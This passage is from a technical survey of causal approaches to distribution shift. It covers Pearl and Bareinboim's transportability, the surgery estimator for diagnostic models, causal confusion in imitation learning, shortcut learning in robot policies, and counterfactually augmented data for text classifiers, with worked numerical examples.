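*Transportability* is the question of whether a causal effect measured in one population can be computed for another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, address it with a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with extra square nodes labelled S. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the populations. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same. If every variable has an arrow from S, a trial in the first population is of no use in the second.

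Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. The S node points only to age, z. With an asterisk for New York, the effect of treatment x on outcome y is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The trial supplies the result for each age group, and New York supplies only the size of each group. Suppose 70% of people in Los Angeles are in the younger group, compared with 40% in New York:

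| | Younger | Older | Los Angeles overall | New York overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 80% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Recovery without treatment | 60% | 30% | 51% | 42% |
| Effect of treatment (points) | 20 | 10 | 17 | 14 |

A hospital in New York that copied the Los Angeles average would expect 17 extra recoveries per 100 patients and get 14.

The formula depends on the graph. Suppose z is a biomarker that the treatment alters, and the cities differ only in how strongly people's biomarkers respond. If nothing hidden influences both the treatment and the biomarker, the weights are P\*(z | x), the share of treated New Yorkers at each biomarker level. For example, suppose 70% of treated patients recover when the biomarker falls and 40% recover when it doesn't. If it falls in 80% of treated patients in Los Angeles but 50% in New York, the recovery rate among treated patients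 is 64% in Los Angeles and 55% in New York.

For more complicated graphs, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). An effect is transportable if the rules can turn it into a formula that uses experimental quantities only from the original population and only passive records from the new one. If no sequence of the rules produces such a formula, none exists without further assumptions.

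### Removing the unstable mechanism

The transport formula needs some data from the new population, which a company that sells a diagnostic model to many hospitals may not have. For this case, *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses selection diagrams to build a predictor from the training data alone.

In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin for the heart. The prescribing policy varies between hospitals, so the S node points to A.

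Choosing a subset of the inputs doesn't help. Aspirin use is a clue to smoking and therefore to cancer, but the strength of that clue depends on the local policy. Chest pain alone is also unreliable, because the policy determines which patients get pain relief. The only stable subset is the empty one, and a model with no inputs predicts the same risk for every patient.

The *surgery estimator* instead predicts as if someone had assigned each patient's aspirin use from outside:

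P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A).

The model's predictions no longer depend on the prescribing policy, so aspirin use doesn't count as evidence of smoking. Aspirin use still affects how much chest pain raises the predicted risk, because pain despite aspirin is more worrying.

To put numbers on this, suppose half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer. Chest pain occurs in 80% of cancer patients without aspirin and 60% of those with it. In patients without cancer the figures are 20% and 10%. In the training hospital, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers take aspirin. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, an ordinary model gives a 54% probability of cancer and the surgery estimator 40%. For one who doesn't, they give 13% and 31%. The mean squared errors of the predicted probabilities in three hospitals are:

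| Who takes aspirin | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of smokers, 10% of non-smokers (training) | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| 50% of both | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| 10% of smokers, 90% of non-smokers | 0.092 | 0.074 | 0.090 |

The surgery estimator is slightly less accurate than the ordinary model in the training hospital, but its error stays nearly the same in the other hospitals. In the last hospital, the ordinary model does worse than assigning every patient the same risk.

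The full procedure is:

1. Draw the graph, including hidden variables, and mark the mechanisms that may change.
2. List the recorded variables those mechanisms generate. These are the ones to intervene on.
3. For each subset of the remaining inputs, check whether the training data determine the resulting prediction. An existing algorithm does this and returns the formula.
4. Fit the formulas, with any kind of model, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

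If no formula passes step 3, the procedure reports failure. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever choosing a stable subset of inputs would succeed, and also in some cases where no useful subset exists.

It can work even when the mechanism behind the disease varies. In the cancer example, the estimator then also drops P(T) and uses only P(C | T, A). This amounts to treating cancer and its absence as equally likely beforehand, which would raise the 40% above to 86%. Such a score may still help rank patients, but a doctor couldn't read it as the probability of cancer.

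Subbaswamy and colleagues' only test on real data used the bicycle rentals from the previous section. They guessed a causal graph and assumed that the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind differ between seasons. For each season of each year, they trained on the other three seasons and tested on that one. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, but its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression, which never did worse than ordinary regression. The researchers attribute the three wins to stability, because ordinary regression did badly in those seasons. But in the season where ordinary regression did worst, its error was 47.7 and the surgery estimator's was 54.8.

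### Three ways to remove an arrow

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, compare methods by how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow from a graph:

- **Choosing inputs** blocks whole paths, so it often discards reliable information too. Invariant causal prediction works this way.
- **Intervening**, as the surgery estimator does, deletes all the arrows into a variable, including the stable ones.
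- **Computing a counterfactual** can delete a single arrow. In a linear model this means subtracting one cause's contribution, so that Z becomes Z − λX, where λ is the effect of X on Z.

Any stable predictor from one level can be rewritten as one from the next, so if counterfactual methods cannot solve a problem, the simpler methods cannot either. The more precise methods require more knowledge. Training data are enough to estimate a prediction from chosen inputs, but they may not determine the result of an intervention, and a counterfactual also requires assumptions about the form of the equations.

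In the pneumonia case, the unstable arrow runs from asthma to intensive care. If the records include who received intensive care, a model that uses this as an input is stable under this graph. Otherwise, the asthma coefficient still includes the arrow's influence.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also measured the trade-off between average and worst-case error. In one simulation, they varied the strength of an unstable arrow around its training value of 5. The ordinary model had the lower average error when the standard deviation of the strength was below about 3.1, but its worst error was always higher. They found the same pattern when they trained on one season of the bicycle data and tested on the others. The ordinary model's average error in new seasons was 51, compared with 58 for a model restricted to humidity and wind speed. However, its errors ranged over 105 points, compared with 35 for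 the restricted model.

### When the graph is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the graph, and a missing S node is enough to invalidate them. Suppose the new hospital in the aspirin example also uses a more sensitive questionnaire, so that 40% of patients without cancer who don't take aspirin report chest pain, instead of 20%. If aspirin use there is unrelated to smoking, patients with pain who don't take aspirin have an 18% probability of cancer, but the surgery estimator still gives 31%. The estimator protects against changes in prescribing but not in the questionnaire, and the training data would not show that the questionnaire had changed.

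In other cases, two graphs fit the same data but require different formulas. Suppose nobody recorded age in the Los Angeles trial, so the two groups are people with high and low language skills. If low skill marks the older people in both cities, reweighting gives the correct effect of 14 points. But if the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill at a different age, the correct effect is the original 17 points. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the recorded data can't distinguish these cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why language skills differ between the cities.

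Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) show in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that the same uncertainty affects the choice of inputs for a diagnostic model. They ask whether a model that predicts a disease from a biomarker, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), should also use the patient's age or body-mass index.

If age influences both the disease and the ECG, the model should include age, because a change in the mix of ages alters the probability of disease given the ECG alone but not the probability given both the ECG and age. In one simulation, a high biomarker level indicated disease in one group of patients and a low level indicated it in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training data, and once its share exceeded 80%, a model that ignored group membership did worse than guessing. In another simulation, where the disease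 had a much stronger effect on the biomarker, leaving out group membership made almost no difference.

If age and disease are correlated only because of a hidden variable, including age in a model can do harm when that correlation changes. In a simulation of this case, models with and without age both lost accuracy. A method that learns features independent of age was slightly more robust than the model without age, but it was not robust in the first simulation, where age did influence the disease.

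Blaas and colleagues also tested models on 21,837 real ECG recordings, raising the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Including age did not reduce the AUC, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The graph with age as a cause requires disease rates within each age group to stay the same, and they had first checked that these rates were about the same in the original and altered test sets. But they had created the shift by sampling patients according to age, which leaves those rates unchanged except by chance. The experiment therefore shows that including age is safe when the graph is right, but not how often the graph is right when a model moves to another hospital.

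The check is useful because a hospital with a few hundred diagnosed patients could compare its own rates with those in the training data before adopting a model. If several graphs remain plausible, the hospital could also compute the prediction under each and see whether the decision changes.

### Clinical tests without a graph

Often nobody can draw the causal graph with confidence. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods instead aim to find relations that hold across several hospitals, using data from each. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* compared seven such methods with ordinary training.

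One task was to predict deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients, with the southern United States as the test region. A model trained in the ordinary way on the other regions reached an AUC of 0.879, while one trained on southern patients reached 0.852. There was evidently no harmful shift to correct, and stronger penalties for instability reduced accuracy.

Chest X-rays were a harder test. The models were trained on two American collections and tested on a foreign one. For eight diagnoses together, ordinary training reached 0.862, a model trained on the foreign collection reached 0.894, and none of the seven methods exceeded 0.857. For pneumonia alone, a method that aligns feature statistics across hospitals reached 0.756, compared with 0.718 for ordinary training, but the ordinary training figure varied by about 0.05 between repetitions.

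For the tests with artificial clues mentioned in the section on tabular tasks, the researchers altered the intensive-care data. One clue was a copy of the outcome that was wrong for a certain share of training patients and for 90% of test patients. In another test, they sampled patients so that far more men than women died in the training regions, with the reverse in the South. The AUCs in the South were:

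| Misleading clue | Ordinary training | Best of the seven methods | Ordinary training without the clue as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the outcome, wrong for about 10% in training | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.879 |
| Copy of the outcome, wrong for about 30% in training | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.879 |
| Gender, after biased sampling | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.766 |

With the strongest clue, even the best special method ranked patients worse than chance. Better validation data helped far more. Choosing the settings using a region where the copy was uninformative raised the AUC of ordinary training on the first task from 0.305 to 0.678.

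Deleting the misleading column worked better than any of the seven methods, as removing the colour did with the digits. But after the biased sampling, a model trained without gender still scored well below the 0.886 of one trained in the South, probably because other measurements, such as weight, also carry information about gender.

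## Imitation learning: policies that copy the wrong cause

A clinical risk model can fail when doctors change how they treat patients. A robot that learns by imitation causes a similar change itself, because once it is in control, its actions determine what it observes next. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, may predict an expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings and still fail in use. One explanation is that the policy relies on inputs that didn't cause the expert's actions. Critics reply that the recordings lack the right situations, and that more interaction or better data would solve the problem without a causal model.

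### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning. Engineers record what an expert observes and does, then train a network to predict the expert's actions from the observations. They don't need to define good performance, which is hard to do for a task like driving.

The recordings mostly cover situations a competent expert gets into. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the learner's errors can take it into states the expert rarely or never visited, where the learner performs worse. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If the policy recovers at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 5. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the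 square of the number of steps.

A standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and engineers add these examples to the training data and repeat the process. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, cite a proof that the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that a single mistake does limited harm. They also note that many human experts can't give such feedback while the learner is running.

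### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The paper calls this mistake *causal misidentification*, and later papers usually call it causal confusion.

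To see why training favours the light, suppose a driver brakes half the time and starts or stops braking once every 50 video frames on average. The light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame, so a policy that copies it is right in 98% of recorded frames. A policy that relies on the view of the road but misclassifies 5% of frames is right in only 95%. But if the copying policy takes control with the brake off, it never brakes and is wrong half the time, while the other policy is still right in 95% of frames.

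The driver's previous action affects the brake light and reflects a situation that usually still exists in the next frame, so the light and the next action are correlated. But if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy must predict the expert's action under interventions on the observation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner that does this for every observation must have the right set of causes. This is a simple result related to the theorem about agents in a later section.

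Real recordings have less obvious versions of the light. A car's recent path contains useful information about its motion, but it also reveals what the driver has just done. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies in the realistic streets of the video game GTA V:

| Measure | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
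| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts vary too much to be convincing alone, but that policy did worse on all three driving measures.

### Searching for the causes

De Haan and colleagues propose to find out which parts of the observation the policy should use:

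1. Describe each observation by separate factors, such as a pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the brake light. For images, they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the image.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations and hide a random subset of the factors each time. The network also receives the *mask*, a list of which factors are visible, so it learns a policy for every possible mask.
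3. Search for the best mask. With *trial runs*, run the policy under different masks, record the total reward and fit a linear regression of reward on the visible factors. Use the regression to choose more promising masks for later runs. With *expert queries*, find states where the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and score masks by how well they predict the answers.
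4. Keep the mask with the best estimated score.

With 30 factors there are more than a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant because it treats each factor's contribution as independent of the others. In the video game Pong, for example, knowing where the ball is helps much less without knowing where the paddle is, so the regression is only an approximation. Trial runs also require a reward, which behavioural cloning doesn't need.

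The recordings alone were not enough to find the causes. De Haan and colleagues tried to find them in MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They first measured how much information each factor gives about the expert's action. The two true causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant previous action gave 0.65. They then measured how much information each factor adds once the previous state and action are known. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant factor's was the highest. The game's physics makes the present state an exact function of the previous state and action, so even a true cause adds no information once those two are known.

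### Results in games and simulations

De Haan and colleagues tested imitation learning on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games, using demonstrations from agents trained by reinforcement learning. They added the previous action to the observation, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. With this addition, cloned policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies trained without the previous action, but earned less reward.

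On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by trial runs found the correct mask within tens of runs and came close to the reward of a policy trained without the previous action. In the Atari games, it always improved on the confounded policy, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained on the same kind of compressed images without the symbol. A form of dropout, which trains the policy with random masks and then shows it everything, helped in only one of the three games.

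Two methods without a causal model also removed the confusion in these simple tasks, but they needed more interaction than the mask search. DAgger eventually reached similar rewards, but it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, far more than the mask search. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) repeatedly runs a policy and adjusts it until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action, so causal confusion did not affect it. It needed about 1,500 runs to match the mask search that used trial runs, but then did better than the mask search that used expert queries. On the Atari games, GAIL did no better than chance, and expert queries also failed to help the mask search.

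The mask search works less well when each number in the observation mixes several factors. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating MountainCar's observation, so that every number contained a little of the previous action. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries.

### The case that feedback is the problem

Spencer and colleagues argue that these experiments have no hidden confounder, because the learner observes everything the expert uses. Cloning would then recover the expert's policy, given a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to limited data or an unsuitable network, combined with feedback from the policy's actions to its later inputs.

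In the brake light example, this argument depends on how accurately the learner reads the road. If it reads the road perfectly, the driver's action always agrees with that reading, even in the 2% of frames where the action disagrees with the light. With enough data, a flexible network will then learn to ignore the light. But if the learner misreads the road in 5% of frames, the light is right in 72% of the cases where the light and that reading conflict. More recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the network's reliance on the light.

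DAgger can correct this without anyone identifying the light as the problem. Suppose each round adds as many frames as the original recordings had. In the first round, the car never brakes, and the expert says it should have braked in half the frames. The retrained car brakes when the road requires it, but then keeps braking, because the light still predicts braking whenever it is on. In the second round, the expert says the car should often have released the brake. After that, following the road is the better rule whether the light is on or off.

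Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy one, the network can represent the expert's policy, and collecting more data is enough. In the hard one, it can't, and the expert never visits some states that the learner reaches, so only new advice from the expert will help. Between these is a "Goldilocks" regime, in which the network is imperfect but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. For this they propose ALICE, a family of methods that use a simulator and the original recordings. One version works as follows:

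1. Run the current policy in the simulator.
2. Estimate how much more often it reaches each kind of state than the expert did.
3. Weight the expert's recorded actions by this ratio, retrain, and repeat.

This is the standard correction for covariate shift, but each new policy changes the shift. In the example, frames in which the car should brake but the light is still off make up 1% of the recordings and half of the frames the copying policy encounters, so they would receive a weight of 50.

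The evidence for the critics' diagnosis is that ordinary cloning left ALICE almost no room for improvement on the standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, the average reward on MountainCar was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. On a simulated walking robot, adding the previous action lowered the average from 5,349 to 4,451, but the results varied so much that the drop may be due to chance. Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimisation and different networks. Poor training therefore probably caused some of the original failures.

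Spencer and colleagues also cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues, who used an adversarial network to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. In that comparison, cloning with the same improved architecture but no adversary often earned about as much reward as DAgger. However, Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert uses information the learner lacks.

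### When the expert knows more than the learner

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when a learner can match an expert who observes more than it does. In their example, a drone films cars on a highway. A driver chooses an acceleration X based on the speeds and positions Z of the cars and the tail light L of the car in front. The drone records X and Z, but not L or the quality of the driving, Y.

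Suppose all the variables are 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when Z and L are equal and 0 when they differ, and the driver always takes it. L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z is, so in the recordings the driver seems to accelerate at random. A learner that copies this behaviour exactly is right half the time, and no other policy based on Z does better.

To decide whether imitation is possible, Zhang and colleagues give a test on the causal graph:

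- Delete the arrows that leave the action X.
- Look for a set of variables, all available to the learner, that blocks every remaining path between X and Y.
- If there is one, copy the expert's probabilities of each action given those variables. The learner's results will then have the same distribution as the expert's.
- If there is none, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every model with that graph.

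The two graphs for the highway differ by one arrow:

| Causes of the driver's action X | Causes of the quality Y | Can the learner match the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Z and the tail light L | X, Z and L | No, because the path X ← L → Y remains open |
| Z and the tail light L | X and Z | Yes, by copying the driver's actions given Z |

In the second graph, the driver may react to the tail light out of habit, but whether the reaction is good depends only on the speeds and positions. The learner can't reproduce each action, but it can match how often the driver chooses each action in a given situation, which is enough.

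The choice of inputs can matter even with unlimited data. In another version, the drone records whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car responds to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects Y. If it brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather is the more likely reason. The driver reacts to the tail light, so among cases where the left car brakes, the driver's action carries information about the weather, while the learner's action does not. Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data based on highway recordings. When the learner used only the front car's speed, its distribution of Y differed from the expert's by 0.0018. Adding the left car as an input raised the difference to 0.2937. More data from the same drone would not remove this gap, but the right graph shows which input to leave out.

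When the graph test fails, the recorded probabilities sometimes still make imitation possible. Suppose the action affects Y only through a recorded variable S, and the data determine the action's effect on S. Suppose also that S equals 1 in 60% of the expert's cases, and would equal 1 in 30% of cases under action 0 and 80% under action 1. A learner that chooses action 1 in 60% of cases will then match the expert's rate for S, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. Under the conditions Zhang and colleagues give, it will also reproduce the expert's distribution of Y.

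These results cover a single decision. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a corresponding test for a series of decisions. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers independences that hold only in some contexts. As with the clinical methods, the conclusions depend on the graph being correct.

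### Using the expert's gaze

People usually look at what matters for their next action, so their gaze may show which parts of an image to use. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where the expert looks and turn each gaze point into a bright spot on a map of the image. The map also includes fainter spots for the moments just before and after. During training, they minimise

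cloning error + λ · (difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map)².

The weight λ determines how closely the network's activity must follow the expert's gaze. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

The GABRIL study collected 1,160 minutes of people playing Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in a simulator. It reports that GABRIL's improvement over cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in the games and 76% larger in the driving test. If the next best method had gained 10 points over cloning, GABRIL would have gained about 28 in the games and 18 in the driving test. These percentages compare gains, so they don't show how well the policies performed.

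The method assumes that irrelevant objects don't affect where the expert looks, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted. Their proof of robustness also requires the gaze map to contain everything the policy needs, which they don't expect in practice. If a driver glances at a traffic light, for instance, the map would show where the light is but not whether it is red. They therefore use gaze to guide training alongside the expert's actions, rather than as the policy's only source of information.

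### A robot arm with distracting cubes

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a causal method with a change to the training data. In the paper's simulation, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to a second arm. Every demonstration also has six other cubes on the table, whose colours and positions never change. These cubes are absent from the test.

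The baseline, Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), predicts a sequence of future movements from a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints. Causal-ACT adds the mask method of de Haan and colleagues, with 50 trial runs to choose a mask over the image features. In the training scene, ACT succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%. Chen and colleagues also trained ACT on demonstrations in which the number, colours and positions of the other cubes varied, a technique called *domain randomisation*. The success rates without the distracting cubes were:

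| Method | Other cubes in training | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Always the same six | 23 |
| ACT with varied cubes | Always six | 34 |
| ACT with varied cubes | One to six, with six in 69% of cases | 48 |
| ACT with varied cubes | One to six, with six in 49% of cases | 61 |
| ACT with varied cubes | One to six, all equally likely | 91 |
| Causal-ACT | Always the same six | 82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | Always the same six | 48 |
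| Causal-ACT with every feature visible | Always the same six | 2 |

The best data remedy did better than Causal-ACT, but it required demonstrations in scenes with fewer cubes, which are more like the test scenes. Causal-ACT did better than all the other forms of randomisation and needed no new demonstrations. It is therefore most useful when nobody can predict how the scene will change or when recording more varied demonstrations is impractical.

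It is less clear that Causal-ACT works by finding causes. A random mask raised the success rate from 23% to 48%, so over 40% of the improvement came without any search. Fifty trial runs can't determine the separate effects of 153,600 image features, and the search may simply have found a mask that works well. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the distracting cubes were present during the trial runs. If the cubes were absent, Causal-ACT had information about the test scene that plain ACT lacked.

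Chen and colleagues argue that their method, unlike the original, doesn't need separate factors. Their proof shows that the action is a well-defined function of its causes even if the features influence one another, but not that a mask can separate causes from distractions when a single feature mixes both. This mixing was the difficulty with the rotated observation in MountainCar.

### Recording better demonstrations

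Large robot policies also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three such policies consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task appears in one part of the collection and the Coke task only in another. Xing and colleagues argue that the policies learn shortcuts because each part has little variety and the parts barely overlap.

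Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and share no objects or camera angles. Within each one, the choice of object is unrelated to the angle. In the combined data, however, the angle reveals the laboratory and so narrows down the object. Xing and colleagues measure this link by the normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 if each determines the other. In this case it equals

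4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of objects and angles within the laboratories, in bits. With one object and one angle per laboratory, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The angle still reveals the laboratory exactly, so more variety within each laboratory weakens the shortcut without removing it. If both laboratories used the same objects equally often, the link would be 0.

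They tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions. In the extra training data, one instruction always came with one camera angle and a second instruction with another. They then swapped the angles:

| Extra training data | Tendency to follow the camera angle (0 is best) | Success with swapped angles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, each with its own angle | 0.6 | 20 |
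| The same, plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 75 |
| The same, plus artificial images from the other angle | 0.15 | 55 |

The third object broke the link between angle and task, although the original two instructions still had only one recorded angle each. Xing and colleagues kept the same training method and used causal knowledge to choose the data, which required recognising that the camera angle should not affect the task. They didn't compare this approach with a causal training method, so the result doesn't show which would work better on a large collection.

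More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Because each angle now identified a single task, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero on new combinations of task and angle.

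## Text classifiers and reward models trained on counterfactual edits

In the robot experiment with swapped camera angles, adding one object to the training data removed most of a misleading correlation. Text allows a more direct remedy because sentences are easy to rewrite. *Counterfactual augmentation* means editing only the part of a text that should determine its label, so that the label changes, and training on both versions. People did this by hand for film reviews. Language models now do it for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In both cases, the result depends on which parts of the text the editor changes.

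### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked online workers to edit film reviews to reverse their verdicts, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports film, a worker changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and the rating from three stars out of ten to eight.

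A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treats the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Suppose 70% of the reviews that contain "horror" are negative. The workers have no reason to change the word, so 70% of the edited versions that contain it are positive. The word is then equally common in both classes of the combined data, so it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

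The table gives accuracies (%) for a linear model based on word counts and for BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of text:

| Training reviews | Word counts, original test | Word counts, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
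| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The linear model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones, and eleven times as much original data raised its accuracy by only ten points. BERT had much less to gain from training on edited reviews. The edited test also favours models trained on edited text, because the same group of workers wrote the edits for both training and testing. Those edits left traces that let BERT distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time.

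Text from other sources is a fairer test. With the training set kept at 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, models trained on the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

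The whole study, including a second task, cost $10,778 in payments to workers. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, avoided this expense by having a program replace the words that determine the label with their antonyms. On texts edited by people, their classifier was 12% to 25% more accurate than one trained only on the original data.

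### What the editors left alone

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" implies "Students are indoors". A worker turned this pair into a contradiction by changing the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field. Other workers edited the premises and left the hypotheses unchanged.

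Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT models trained on 8,300 premise-hypothesis pairs. The model trained only on original pairs correctly classified 77.8% of original test pairs and 44.6% of pairs with an edited premise. The model trained on a mixture of original and edited pairs correctly classified 73.5% and 64.6%. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, which is to classify a pair from its hypothesis alone. A smaller network that saw only the hypotheses correctly classified 60.2% of the original test pairs after training on original data, but 44.0% after training on the mixture.

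These gains did not carry over to other inference data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that training on edited pairs generalized no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found one reason for this, which is that training on edits can lead a model to ignore valid features that the editors happened to leave unchanged.

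The arithmetic is the same as for "horror". Suppose 90% of reviews that mention watching a film twice are positive. An editor can make such a review negative by changing "gripping" to "dull" and leaving the second viewing in place. If every editor does this, 90% of the edited reviews that mention a second viewing are negative, and in the combined data mentioning one no longer predicts whether a review is positive. The classifier then ignores good evidence of enjoyment just as it ignores the genre, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

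Both the instruction to avoid unnecessary changes and the variety of possible edits make this more likely. When two workers edited the same film review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both. Each edit therefore changes some of the features that matter and leaves the others alone, as if they were irrelevant. This may do more harm in inference, where changing a number, place or action can create a contradiction, than in reviews, where opinion words carry much of the meaning. Asking several people to edit each text in different ways would help, but it would cost more.

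### Counterfactual invariance

Another approach is to state which attribute should *not* matter and train the model to ignore it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this a formal definition. Let Z be the attribute, such as a review's genre, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

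f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Counterfactual invariance can't be checked directly because nobody observes both versions of a text. But its definition implies that certain quantities are independent in ordinary data, and a training penalty can enforce that independence. Veitch and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

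Two invented cases show why. In the first, a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to match, so the label causes the text. Suppose 30% of horror reviews and 60% of other reviews are positive, and a classifier that ignores genre identifies the verdict correctly 90% of the time. In the second, a rater reads an answer and then marks it as helpful or not, so the text causes the label. Suppose half the long answers and half the short ones are good, and raters mark every good answer as helpful, along with half the bad long ones. A classifier that ignores length distinguishes good answers from bad ones perfectly.

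| | Positive predictions among all texts | Positive predictions among texts with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Horror 34%, others 58% | Horror 90%, others 90% |
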